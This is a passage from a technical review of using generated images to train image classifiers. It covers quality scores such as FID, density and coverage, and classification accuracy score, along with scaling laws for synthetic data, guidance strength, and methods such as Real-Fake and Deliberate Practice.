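Generated backgrounds clearly beat Group DRO on both MetaShift and NICO++, which is better evidence for them than any result on Waterbirds. They also beat recombined parts of real images, the method most similar to pasting in this comparison, by 3.4 points on MetaShift and 2.5 on NICO++, but results vary too much between runs for either lead to be reliable.

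DFR, which tied with the generated-image method on NICO++, normally retrains a model's last layer on validation images. In that test, the validation images are real photographs of autumn and dim scenes, the target conditions. If DFR retrained on them, 115 real photographs were about as useful as more than 6,000 generated ones.

A test could settle the question by using unedited photographs of many classes in many places and leaving some combinations, such as waterbirds on land, out of training. Researchers would train the same network for the same number of steps with equal numbers of generated backgrounds, pasted real backgrounds, or retrieved photographs of the missing combinations. They would choose all training settings without using images of those combinations, then test on several hundred real photographs of each. A further run with a few dozen real examples would show how much a developer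 could gain by photographing the missing combinations.

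## How generated images differ from photographs, and why quality scores miss it

In Liang and colleagues' test, the generated images that lowered worst-group accuracy looked plausible. The usual scores for comparing generators measure realism or prompt following, not how useful the images are for training, so a developer who picks the generator with the best scores may end up with a worse classifier.

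### What the scores measure

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. It first appeared in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) and became the most popular score for image generators. Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, converts each image into a list of features. For each set, the developer calculates the mean of the features, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much the features vary and which ones vary together. With r for real and g for generated, the formula is

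FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first part compares the averages of the two sets, the second compares their spread, and a lower total is better.

With only one feature, the formula becomes (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A generator whose images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has an FID of 2.25, and so does one with a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 2. The two scores are the same even though the first generator's images have lost most of their variety, while the second's are as varied as the real ones but, say, a little too bright.

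CLIPScore uses CLIP's features to measure how well an image matches its prompt. GenEval tests whether a generator gets details such as colour, position and number right, as in a prompt for three green cups. Neither score compares the images with photographs or with each other. A generator that produced nearly the same golden retriever a thousand times could score as well as one that produced a thousand different dogs.

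Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed density and coverage to measure realism and variety separately. Around each real image, they draw a ball in feature space that just reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour. For N real and M generated images:

density = (number of times a generated image falls inside a real image's ball) / (k × M)

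coverage = (number of real images with a generated image in their ball) / N

As a toy example, suppose a single feature describes the setting of nine real photographs of dogs. Three dogs are on grass (at 0, 1 and 2), three are on sofas (10, 11 and 12) and three are in snow (20, 21 and 22). With k = 2, the ball around the middle photograph of each group has a radius of 1, and the other balls have a radius of 2. Two generators each make nine images:

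| Generator | Positions of its images | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nine sharp images of dogs on grass, all between 0.8 and 1.2 | 27/18 = 1.5 | 3/9 = 33% |
| B | Good images at 0.5, 1.5, 10.5, 11.5, 20.5 and 21.5, and failures at 5, 15 and 30 | 18/18 = 1.0 | 9/9 = 100% |

Generator A has the higher density because each of its images lies inside three balls. But none of those images shows a dog in snow, so generator B is probably the better choice for training a classifier, despite its three failures.

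Naeem and colleagues prove that the expected density is exactly 1 when the real and generated images come from the same distribution, so a density above 1 is not a sign of quality. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) illustrates that unusual real images can inflate density because the balls around them are large. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) calls density unreliable as the number of samples grows.

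### Judging generators by the classifiers they train

A more direct test measures synthetic-to-real transfer by training a classifier on a generator's images and testing it on real ones. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, turned this older idea into a standard measure for large generators. They replaced every ImageNet training photograph with a generated image of the same class, trained a ResNet-50 on the generated images, and called its accuracy on real test photographs the classification accuracy score.

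The study compared BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN at the time, with VQ-VAE-2, which learns to compress images into short codes and then generate new codes. BigGAN-deep has a truncation setting that limits how extreme its random inputs can be. Lower values give cleaner but less varied images.

| Training images | FID | Accuracy on real photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 2.5 | 73.1 |
| Real photographs, compressed and restored by VQ-VAE-2 | 8.7 | 69.9 |
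| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.5 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.0 | 7.4 | 39.1 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.5 | 11.8 | 42.7 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 2.0 | 28.7 | 41.0 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 38.1 | 54.8 |

VQ-VAE-2 had the worst FID in the table but made the best training data of any generator. At a truncation of 1.0, BigGAN-deep had a better FID than real photographs that had only been compressed and restored, yet a classifier trained on its images was 31 points less accurate than one trained on those photographs. Across BigGAN-deep's truncation settings, FID and accuracy were almost uncorrelated (0.16).

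Testing generators this way also shows which classes they failed to learn. Classifiers trained on BigGAN-deep's images recognized no real balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas.

However, the classification accuracy score does not predict how much generated images will help when added to real ones. When Ravuri and Vinyals added generated images to the full ImageNet training set, only low-variety images from BigGAN-deep helped, even though they had been poor replacements for real images. The gain was about 0.2 points, counting an answer as correct if the true class was among the classifier's top five guesses. Real photographs already supply variety, so errors in the added images may matter more than their lack of variety.

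### Newer generators can make worse training data

These generators are long out of date. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues ran a similar test on 13 open text-to-image models released from 2022 to 2025. They used each model to make 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, with only the class name as the prompt. They then trained a ResNet-50 on each model's 100,000 images and tested it on real photographs.

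For some of the models, the researchers also trained networks to detect and outline objects. SAM 3, a segmentation model, supplied the boxes and outlines for the generated and real images. Average precision (AP) measures how reliably a network finds objects and how accurately it places boxes around them. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) measures how well its outlines overlap with the labelled ones. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

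| Source of training images | Release | Accuracy on real photographs (%) | Accuracy on the generator's own images (%) | Detection (AP) | Outlining (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | – | 73.0 | – | 20.2 | 75.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | 45.5 | 79.6 | 11.9 | 49.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | February 2024 | 39.4 | 92.6 | 11.0 | 40.2 |
| Flux-dev | August 2024 | 19.3 | 95.5 | 6.5 | 27.9 |
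| Lumina 2.0 | January 2025 | 24.7 | 93.3 | 6.1 | 26.0 |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 9.9 | 97.9 | 3.1 | 12.6 |

The oldest model made the best training data on all three tasks, and the newest made the worst. The decline between them was uneven. Stable Diffusion 3.0, for example, did better than the older Stable Diffusion XL (30.5%). "Turbo" models, which make an image in four steps, led to worse classifiers than their slower counterparts.

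The classifiers had learned to recognize generated images. The one trained on Qwen-Image's output recognized 97.9% of new images from Qwen-Image but only 9.9% of real photographs.

Models that scored higher on CLIPScore and GenEval tended to produce worse training data. One possible reason is that a short prompt such as "golden retriever" specifies little beyond the object, and newer models fill in the rest of the picture the same way each time. Adamkiewicz and colleagues observe that these models often place the object in the centre of the frame, in front of a plain or blurred background.

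The finding applies mainly to short prompts. When the team prompted with detailed captions of real training photographs instead, the newer models recovered much of the loss. A developer with no real images of the target conditions could not write such captions from photographs, but might be able to generate them with a language model.

The study has other limits. It used a guidance strength of 2.0 for all the models, which may have suited some better than others. It did not include closed models or any released after August 2025. The most important limit for unseen conditions is that the test photographs came from ordinary ImageNet, so the experiments didn't test whether a model that generates dull images of golden retrievers might still generate useful images of sandstorms.

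### Texture and fine detail

Adamkiewicz and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from both the training and the test images to find out what was wrong with the generated images. If removing texture, for example, shrinks the gap between real and generated training data, texture is part of the problem.

One test removed texture by converting every image into a depth map, which shows how far each part of the scene is from the camera. A depth map preserves shapes and layout but contains no colours or surface patterns. The opposite test used BagNet, a classifier that looks only at patches of 9 × 9 pixels, which are too small to show an object's shape.

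The gap was smaller than usual with depth maps and larger than usual with BagNet, so the generated textures were less faithful than the generated shapes. The shapes were also imperfect, and the models that made better training data did better on both tests. Detailed captions improved the shapes but did little for the textures. Geng and colleagues had also attributed part of their gap between generated and retrieved images to visual flaws left by the generator.

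A second pair of tests separated coarse detail from fine detail. An image can be broken down into patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies make up gradual changes, such as the shading of a sky, and high frequencies make up fine detail, such as fur. In natural photographs, the strength of these patterns falls roughly as f^(−α), where f is the frequency and α is a positive constant. Earlier research had found that images from diffusion models depart from this rule, often with high-frequency patterns that are too strong.

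The team trained classifiers on images that kept only low frequencies (low-pass filtering) or only high ones (high-pass filtering). The gap between real and generated training data was larger for the high frequencies. The paper's methods section swaps the two filters' definitions, but its results make sense only with the usual ones.

Some of the damage to fine detail comes from the autoencoder that compresses and restores images in a latent diffusion model. To isolate its effect, the team passed real photographs through only the autoencoders of three generators. They trained classifiers on the restored photographs and tested them on untouched ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

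| Autoencoder applied to the training photographs | Normal images | High frequencies only | Low frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 51.6 | 64.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 70.5 | 37.6 | 63.1 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 69.7 | 37.1 | 62.8 |
| Flux | 70.6 | 37.7 | 63.4 |

The autoencoders lowered accuracy by about 14 points on high-frequency images but by only two to three points on normal ones. Ravuri and Vinyals found a similar loss of three points in 2019, when they trained on photographs restored by VQ-VAE-2. The autoencoder therefore explains only a small part of the gap, which is 27.5 points even for Stable Diffusion 1.5. It also cannot explain why newer models do worse, because Flux's autoencoder lowered accuracy no more than Stable Diffusion 1.5's.

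Editing a photograph using SDEdit with Stable Diffusion also sends the whole image through the autoencoder, so even a very mild edit will lose some fine detail. Liu and colleagues avoided this for the labelled object by pasting its original pixels back into the edited image.

### Missing variety

Adamkiewicz and colleagues used density and coverage to compare the generated images with the real training photographs. The classifiers were generally more accurate when coverage was high and density was low. Like generator A in the toy example, many of the generators that made poor training data produced images crowded into a small part of the range of real photographs.

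A few others, including Stable Diffusion XL and the 2024 model Sana, had both low density and low coverage. This suggests their images differed from photographs altogether. Stable Diffusion XL, for instance, tends to produce art-like pictures when the prompt doesn't specify a style. Detailed captions raised coverage substantially, but the paper is inconsistent about whether they raised or lowered density.

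The lack of variety also shows up as an asymmetry. A classifier trained on real photographs does fairly well on generated images, but a classifier trained on generated images does badly on real photographs. Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023), in *Diversity and Diffusion*, measured this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and all 1,000 ImageNet classes, after rewriting 105 ambiguous prompts:

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy (%) |
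|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 80.8 |
| Real | Generated | 72.2 |
| Generated | Generated | 98.8 |
| Generated | Real | 26.3 |

The usual explanation is that generated images are too typical of their class. If every generated wolf is a grey animal in full view and every generated husky is a close-up of a blue-eyed face, a classifier can separate them with a crude rule, without learning the finer differences needed to tell a real wolf from a real husky seen from behind. A classifier trained on real photographs must learn those differences, and it classifies the typical examples easily.

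Marwood and colleagues also measured variety directly, by calculating how far the images in each class lay from the class average in CLIP's feature space. The mean squared distance for the generated images was about 40% of that for ImageNet photographs.

They also tried a version of FID that uses CLIP's features. The part that compares averages correlated strongly with classifier accuracy, but the part that compares spread did not. This is surprising, since a loss of variety should appear in the spread.

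### Matching the distribution of real photographs

If generated images make poor training data because their distribution differs from that of real photographs, one remedy is to train the generator to match it. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Fake*, did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They made three changes:

- They fine-tuned the generator on the real training set, with an extra term in the loss that rewards a close match between the two distributions.
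- They added the average CLIP features of each class to the prompt, along with a caption.
- They started each image from the latent of a real photograph instead of from pure noise, as SDEdit does.

The extra term is easy to understand from the ordinary diffusion loss. Let e_i be the noise in the i-th image of a batch of n, and let ê_i be the network's prediction of it. Then

‖(1/n) Σ (e_i − ê_i)‖² ≤ (1/n) Σ ‖e_i − ê_i‖²

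The ordinary loss, on the right side, counts every error. The new term, on the left, averages the errors first, so errors in opposite directions cancel. For two images with errors of +1 and −1, the new term is 0 and the ordinary loss is 1. If both errors are +1, both terms equal 1. The new term therefore puts extra weight on errors that shift all the images in the same direction.

A ResNet-50 reached 70.9% accuracy when trained on as many generated images as there are photographs in ImageNet, 76.0% when trained on ten times as many, and 79.6% when trained on real photographs. Training a similar network on Bansal and Grover's generated images had given 32.4%.

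Most of the improvement came from using real photographs as starting points. On a subset of 100 classes, images from the unmodified generator gave 66.0% accuracy. Starting from real photographs raised this to 76.3% without any fine-tuning, and the full method reached 80.0%. The distribution-matching term added only 0.5 to 1.5 points, depending on which other components were used. *Real-Fake* is therefore closer to editing photographs than to generating images from text, and it needs a full set of real photographs from the conditions it matches.

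Yuan, Zhang and colleagues also tested their ImageNet classifiers on shifted images. Figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 79.6 | 74.7 | 28.1 | 39.4 | 8.1 |
| Generated, same number | 70.9 | 67.2 | 21.9 | 35.4 | 4.5 |
| Generated, ten times as many | 76.0 | 73.0 | 29.2 | 41.0 | 11.3 |
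| Real and generated | 79.9 | 75.7 | 29.0 | 40.5 | 9.0 |

Models trained on generated images beat those trained on a tenth as many real images by a small margin of one to three points on sketches, renditions and ImageNet-A, but were less accurate on ordinary photographs. Bansal and Grover's much larger gain on sketches mostly disappeared when they fine-tuned their generator on ImageNet. Matching the source photographs more closely seems to help most in familiar conditions. A developer preparing for unfamiliar conditions needs images that differ from those photographs in the right way.

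### Scores that track training value

*Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports that applying artistic styles to generated images made their FID worse but made them better training data. Classifiers trained only on generated images of 200 classes were most robust to corruption when every image was stylized, and most accurate on ordinary images when 80% were. These results are evidence against using FID as a guide, whereas Wang and colleagues had claimed in 2023 that generated images with a low FID lead to high accuracy, both on ordinary images and under attack.

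Which quality score works best can also depend on the class. In *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026) generated 275,472 images of seven kinds of skin lesion and used each of 16 quality scores to select a training set from them. The set selected using FID was the best for recognizing vascular lesions, but no better than a random one for recognizing dermatofibromas, a rarer kind. The generator setting with the best FID was also the one whose images were closest to the real training photographs. A generator that copies its training data can have an excellent FID even though its images add nothing new.

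Kumarasinghe and colleagues then weighted each score by how well it had worked for each class. This raised a 0-to-1 measure of classification performance by about 0.015 over selection by FID, and by about 0.03 over random selection. The gain over FID was statistically significant for their main classifier, but the method did not help a ResNet-50. They had to train a classifier for each score to find the weights, so a developer using the method still has to train classifiers to judge the images.

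Nam, Yeo and Kim (2026), in *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data*, tried to predict the value of a training set without training anything. They work at GenGenAI, a South Korean company, and their score is called CCDM. It sorts images into groups by the number and size of the objects they show, and sometimes also by the most common class. It then compares generated and real images within each group:

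CCDM = D_within + D_overall × D_mix

D_within is the average distance between real and generated images in the same group, D_overall is the distance between the two full sets, and D_mix measures how much the proportions of the groups differ. The distances can be computed with FID or another existing score. Comparing crowded streets only with other crowded streets should make differences in appearance easier to detect.

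The team fine-tuned Flux-dev on two detection datasets, COCO (everyday scenes) and VisDrone (aerial views), and generated 18 training sets for each dataset, using different settings. They trained a detector on every generated set and on one or two sets of real images. They then ranked the sets by how well the detectors performed and compared this ranking with the one each score predicted. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

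| Score | COCO | VisDrone |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 0.912 | 0.889 |
| Version of CCDM that did best on COCO | 0.976 | 0.862 |
| Version of CCDM that did best on VisDrone | 0.529 | 0.957 |

A different version of CCDM was best on each of the two datasets. Each beat FID on the dataset where it was best but did worse than FID on the other, so a developer with a new dataset would not know which version to trust. FID did well here, perhaps because all the generated sets came from one model and shared the same layouts.

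In a separate test, Nam and colleagues also varied the content of the sets. FID ranked aerial images limited to, for example, a single dominant class as closer to the target than varied images from another source, because the limited set came from the same footage as the target. Several versions of CCDM ranked the varied images as closer.

*Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction* (Desai and Narendra, 2026) proposes another score, for developers who have images without the thing they want to detect and use a generator to add it. The score measures whether the generator's changes point in the directions a classifier would need to separate images with that thing from images without it. Desai and Narendra report that the score correlates strongly with classifier performance on five datasets.

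For unseen conditions, the harder problem is finding real images to compare with. FID, density, coverage and CCDM all need them. A developer with none from the target conditions can only use source images, and a good score then means the generated images resemble what the developer already has. Nam and colleagues found that CCDM still works when the real images are unlabelled, with a rank correlation of at least 0.936 on COCO, so a developer with unlabelled footage of fog could use it to choose between sets of generated fog. But their smaller reference set contained 548 real images, and a developer with that many photographs of the target conditions could also label them and train on them directly.

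## Does adding more generated images keep helping?

A developer who has chosen a generator still has to decide how many images to make. A generator can keep producing images after real photographs run out, for as long as someone pays for the computing time. If accuracy kept rising with the number of generated images, using more of them might make up for their flaws.

### Power laws

In many machine learning tasks, error falls with the number of training images N according to a power law:

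error = a · N^(−b)

Here a is a constant, and the exponent b sets how quickly the error falls. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line with a slope of −b. Halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as many images. A classifier with 40% error after a million images would need four million images to reach 20% if b is 0.5, and about a billion if b is 0.1.

The formula assumes that error can fall to zero. If the generator always draws certain classes wrongly, more images will not help with those classes, and a better formula is

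error = c + a · N^(−b)

where c is a floor. Suppose c is 20% and b is 0.5. A classifier with 60% error after one million images would have 40% after four million, 30% after 16 million and 25% after 64 million.

### Generated images against photographs

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, tested three text-to-image models: Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen and Muse. They trained classifiers from scratch on generated images of the ImageNet classes, using between 125,000 and 64 million images from Stable Diffusion and up to 8 million from the other two. For comparison, they trained the same network on ImageNet photographs.

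The classifiers' loss, which is high when they give the correct class a low probability, fell as a power law as the number of generated training images grew from 125,000 to 4 million. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the power law had a clearly smaller exponent for generated images than for real ones, even with the best combination of generator, prompt and guidance strength, so adding generated images reduced the loss more slowly.

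Fan and colleagues show their exponents only as plots, but their accuracy tables allow a rough estimate of the exponents for shifted test sets. The table gives the exponent b for the error rate, calculated from accuracy at 125,000 and one million training images. Each value comes from only two measurements, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

| Training images | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
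|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Stable Diffusion, class names, default guidance | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Stable Diffusion, CLIP's 80 templates | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Stable Diffusion, captions of ImageNet photographs | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Imagen, captions of ImageNet photographs | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Muse, captions of ImageNet photographs | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

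If these trends continued, halving the error on ImageNet-V2 would take about nine times as many photographs, or about 60 times as many Stable Diffusion images made from captions. Halving it on ImageNet-R would take nearly 60 times as many photographs, but only about 14 times as many images made with the templates. Some of the templates name the missing styles, which accounted for much of the gain in Bansal and Grover's tests.

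Replacing a photograph also takes more generated images as the developer's photograph collection grows. On ImageNet-V2, training on 250,000 photographs gave 45.1% accuracy, and training on one million Stable Diffusion images made from captions gave 45.3%, so it took about four generated images to replace each photograph. With 500,000 photographs, accuracy was 55.7%, which 64 million generated images did not quite match. This is consistent with Fan and colleagues' advice that generated images are particularly useful to developers with fewer than about 500,000 real ones. They did not include retrieved photographs in their comparison. In Geng and colleagues' tests, retrieved photographs did at least as well as an equal number of generated images.

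For unseen conditions, the type of shift matters more than the number of photographs. Training on one million template images gave 52.9% on ImageNet-R and 33.5% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 42.2% and 31.2% for the full set of 1.3 million photographs. But on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, which consist of camera photographs, no quantity tested from any of the three generators matched the full photograph set.

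### Classes that more images did not help

Fan and colleagues attribute the weak scaling mainly to classes that the generators cannot depict. To test this, they fitted a separate scaling exponent for each of the 1,000 classes using Stable Diffusion's images, and used an accurate pretrained classifier to label a sample of those images. Classes that the classifier recognized more reliably tended to have larger exponents.

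The team describes three kinds of class. "Easy" classes reached good accuracy with few images, "scaling" classes started badly but improved steadily with more, and "poor" classes started badly and did not improve. For the bighorn sheep, a scaling class, generated images gave better results than photographs even when the whole training set had fewer than a million images, and the gap widened as the set grew. The night snake, the European green lizard and the tape player were poor classes for all three generators.

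Classes that the generator depicts poorly act like the floor c in the second formula. Before paying for millions of images, a developer can look for these classes by generating a few dozen images of each class and checking whether they show the right thing.

Fan and colleagues found almost no correlation between the variety of images in a class and that class's exponent. This seems to count against the idea that generated images stop helping because they are too alike, but the researchers measured variety on only 50 images per class and suspect that noise hid a relationship.

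### Beyond four million images

The power law stopped holding above about four million images. Increasing the number of template images sixteenfold, from 250,000 to four million, raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 29.0% to 66.4%. Another sixteenfold increase, to 64 million, added only 2.9 percentage points.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the network was too small to learn from so many images. With a larger network, the line stayed roughly straight up to eight million images. The training schedule may also have contributed, because the number of training steps grew more slowly than the dataset, so the network saw each image fewer times in the largest sets. A third possibility is that the additional generated images added little variety. Photographs can't show which explanation is right, because ImageNet's training set has only 1.3 million images.

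CLIP training allows a larger comparison, because LAION-400M supplies hundreds of millions of real images with captions. The team used Stable Diffusion to make a second image for each caption, then trained CLIP models on the generated images, the real ones or both. When training on both, they picked one of a caption's two images at random at each step. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. The last column is for models trained on twice as many real images and captions, with no generated images.

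| Captions | Generated images | Real images | Both | Real images, twice as many captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.1 | 3.8 | 9.4 | 10.6 |
| 4 million | 19.8 | 21.7 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| 16 million | 37.7 | 43.8 | 48.2 | 50.5 |
| 64 million | 48.0 | 55.1 | 56.4 | 61.4 |
| 371 million | 55.7 | 66.8 | 66.6 | – |

Generated images scaled almost as well as real ones here, and much better than they had in ordinary classifier training. Adding them to real images more than doubled accuracy at one million captions, but the benefit shrank to 1.3 points at 64 million and disappeared at 371 million. Doubling the real data worked better in every available comparison, as it did in Kua and Song's experiments, although those CLIP models also processed twice as many examples during training. A developer who can collect more real images cheaply should probably do so first.

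### Pre-training for new cameras

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues found diminishing returns in a test closer to real deployment (*On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, 2023). They pre-trained networks on various image collections, fine-tuned them on about 130,000 wildlife photographs from iWildCam, and measured effective robustness on photographs from other cameras.

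With 150,000 images, pre-training on Stable Diffusion's output gave about as much effective robustness as pre-training on photographs from ImageNet or from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal pictures. With 1.2 million images, the Stable Diffusion set did slightly worse than the photographs. Both Stable Diffusion sets did much better than an equal number of computer-drawn fractals, so natural-looking content helped.

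Ramanujan and colleagues suspect that additional Stable Diffusion images add little variety, because the objects tend to be centred and the scenes uncluttered. Their experiments with photographs give this explanation only weak support. When they kept the number of photographs constant but drew each broad class from a third as many subclasses, robustness did not change. Pre-training on inanimate objects also gave about the same robustness as pre-training on animals, although the final task was identifying animals. However, a set with few subclasses can still show many different scenes, so the experiments leave open whether repeated scenes are the problem.

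### Generating the images a classifier finds difficult

If most additional images repeat what a classifier already knows, a developer could generate fewer and choose them better. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* describes a way of doing this during training:

1. Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes an initial set of images from class names, and a classifier starts to learn from them.
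2. At regular intervals, the program tests the classifier on real validation photographs.
3. When accuracy has stopped improving for a set number of tests, the generator makes a new batch of images that the current classifier finds difficult.
4. The program adds the batch to the training set and training resumes.
5. The cycle repeats until a final phase, in which the program adds no more images and lowers the learning rate.

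The measure of difficulty is entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to each class. With two classes, a classifier that is 99% sure has an entropy of 0.06, and one that is split evenly has an entropy of 0.69. At each denoising step, the program estimates the finished image, calculates the classifier's entropy on that estimate, and adjusts the image slightly to raise the entropy.

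The kinds of images that the classifier finds difficult change during training. For the prompt "school bus", the method at first produced buses in odd colours or in grey. Later, once the classifier had presumably learned to handle variations in colour, the method produced buses with unusual shapes and viewpoints.

On 100 ImageNet classes, Deliberate Practice used 400,000 images to match the accuracy of training on three million images generated in advance. On all 1,000 classes, it achieved higher accuracy with 640,000 images than training on 13 million generated in advance. Each guided image takes 1.82 times as long to make as an unguided one, so a twentyfold reduction in images cuts generation time about elevenfold.

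Favoring difficult images too strongly eventually lowered accuracy. The team thinks this is because some images with very high entropy are harmful outliers. An image may confuse the classifier because it shows a bus from an unfamiliar angle, or because the generator drew something that isn't a bus.

The next table compares accuracy, in per cent, for the method's largest ImageNet run and for other training sets. The two sets made in advance are from Fan and colleagues. Training schedules differ between rows.

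| Training images | Number | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 1.3 million | 70.9 | 32.5 | 44.6 |
| Class names, made in advance | 64 million | 46.0 | 32.4 | 52.5 |
| Class names, Deliberate Practice | 9.1 million | 49.3 | 36.0 | 57.2 |
| CLIP's 80 templates, made in advance | 4 million | 47.4 | 42.6 | 66.4 |

Classifiers trained on Deliberate Practice images beat those trained on a set seven times as large on all three tests. They also beat classifiers trained on photographs at recognizing sketches and renditions, by about 15 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 16 on ImageNet-R in the 100-class version. But training on four million images made with the templates, without any feedback from the classifier, worked even better on both. A developer who can name the target style may gain more from putting it in the prompt than from searching for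 difficult images.

The method also needs labelled real photographs to detect a plateau, and the ImageNet experiments used 50,000. If the developer has none from the target conditions, these must come from the source conditions. The program then triggers image generation when accuracy stalls on familiar photographs, but nothing in the procedure directs the generator towards unseen conditions such as a sandstorm.

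### More images or more scenes?

The curves may be flattening because classifiers have little use for more images, or because the added images show too few new scenes. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* includes a relevant experiment in its appendix. Adamkiewicz and colleagues increased the number of generated images to 500 per class and prompted the generators with the class name alone, a different detailed caption for every image, or 100 captions per class, each used for five images.

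For Qwen-Image, Flux-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5, accuracy grew much faster with unique captions than with class names. Reusing captions also slowed improvement more for these models than for those that do well with class names alone. Newer generators tend to produce similar images from the same prompt, so five images from one caption probably help far less than five images from five captions. Liu and colleagues' results with edited photographs are compatible with this, since additional backgrounds stayed useful while additional colours did not.

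The captions describe real training photographs, so the sets with unique captions drew on five times as many photographs as those with repeated captions. Some of the advantage of unique captions may come from this additional real information. The largest sets in this comparison also had only 100,000 images, far fewer than the number at which the curves from Fan and colleagues flatten.

On ImageNet-V2, accuracy with caption prompts rose by 5.4 points between one and two million images, but by only 2.3 points between four and 64 million. Reused captions may be part of the cause, since ImageNet has only about 1.3 million photographs to caption and larger sets presumably had to repeat some. They can't be the only cause, because accuracy with bare class names levelled off at about the same size, even though those prompts had been repeating from the start.

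*CLUE* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2025) varied the generator instead of the prompts. It generated endoscope pictures of the ear, using one fixed prompt for each of three diagnoses. Its version of Stable Diffusion also receives a randomly drawn "style" learned from real images. A classifier trained on this generator's images, ten times as many as in the real training set, had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 83.2%, compared with 73.8% for the same number of images from an ordinary fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with the same prompts. On an outside dataset, the scores were 76.8% and 60.6%. The new generator's images were more varied but also much closer to real ones by FID, so variety may explain only part of the gain.

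To test whether the number of images or the number of scenes limits accuracy, researchers could hold the total at one million images and vary only the number of scenes. One set might show 1,000 scenes 1,000 times each, another 100,000 scenes 10 times each, and a third one million scenes once each. All three should give similar accuracy if the number of images is the limit. If the number of scenes is the limit, the third should do best, and making more images of the same 1,000 scenes should hardly help.

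A language model would have to write the scene descriptions, so that no set benefited from more real photographs than the others. The researchers would also need a network large enough for every set, the same number of training steps for each, and a check that the images show the right class. Testing on photographs taken in bad weather or with unfamiliar cameras would show whether new scenes prepare a classifier for new conditions or only for ordinary ones.

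## How prompts, guidance and filtering trade diversity against correct labels

Developers can get more varied training images by prompting the generator for unusual scenes, letting it follow prompts less closely, or filtering out fewer odd results. Each of these methods also adds more mislabeled images to the training set.

### How guidance works

Classifier-free guidance is the technique behind a diffusion model's guidance strength setting. During training, the program sometimes replaces the caption with an empty one, so the network learns to predict noise both with and without a description. During generation, the program makes both predictions at every denoising step and exaggerates the difference between them:

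ê = e(x_t, ∅) + w · [e(x_t, c) − e(x_t, ∅)]

Here x_t is the noisy image, c is the prompt, ∅ is the empty prompt, e is the predicted noise and w is the guidance strength. At w = 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. At Stable Diffusion's default of 7.5, the result is 7.5 times as far from the empty-prompt prediction as it is at w = 1.

Predicting noise amounts to estimating which small changes would make an image more probable. By Bayes' rule, the formula therefore favours images in proportion to

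p(x | c) · p(c | x)^(w − 1)

The first factor is the model's ordinary distribution of images for the prompt. The second is the probability of the prompt given the image, raised to a power that grows with w. The relation describes each denoising step separately, so the finished images follow it only roughly.

Suppose half of a model's images for "sheepdog" show the dog in full view, with p(c | x) = 0.9, and half show it partly hidden by a gate, with p(c | x) = 0.5. At w = 2, the partly hidden dogs make up 36% of the images. At w = 7.5, they make up only 2%, even though they are all correctly labeled. Stronger guidance also removes images with no dog, because their p(c | x) is even lower.

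The formula can also keep unwanted things out of an image. *Context-Guided Responsible Data Augmentation with Diffusion Models* (Islam and Akhtar, 2025) replaces the empty prompt with a "negative prompt" that describes those things, which steers the image away from them.

### Guidance and prompt wording on 100 classes

Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2023), in *Fake it till you make it*, tested four kinds of prompt at two guidance strengths. They replaced the roughly 127,000 photographs of 100 ImageNet classes with images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each generated set, and measured its accuracy on real images. The table gives the results in per cent.

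| Prompt | Guidance strength | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
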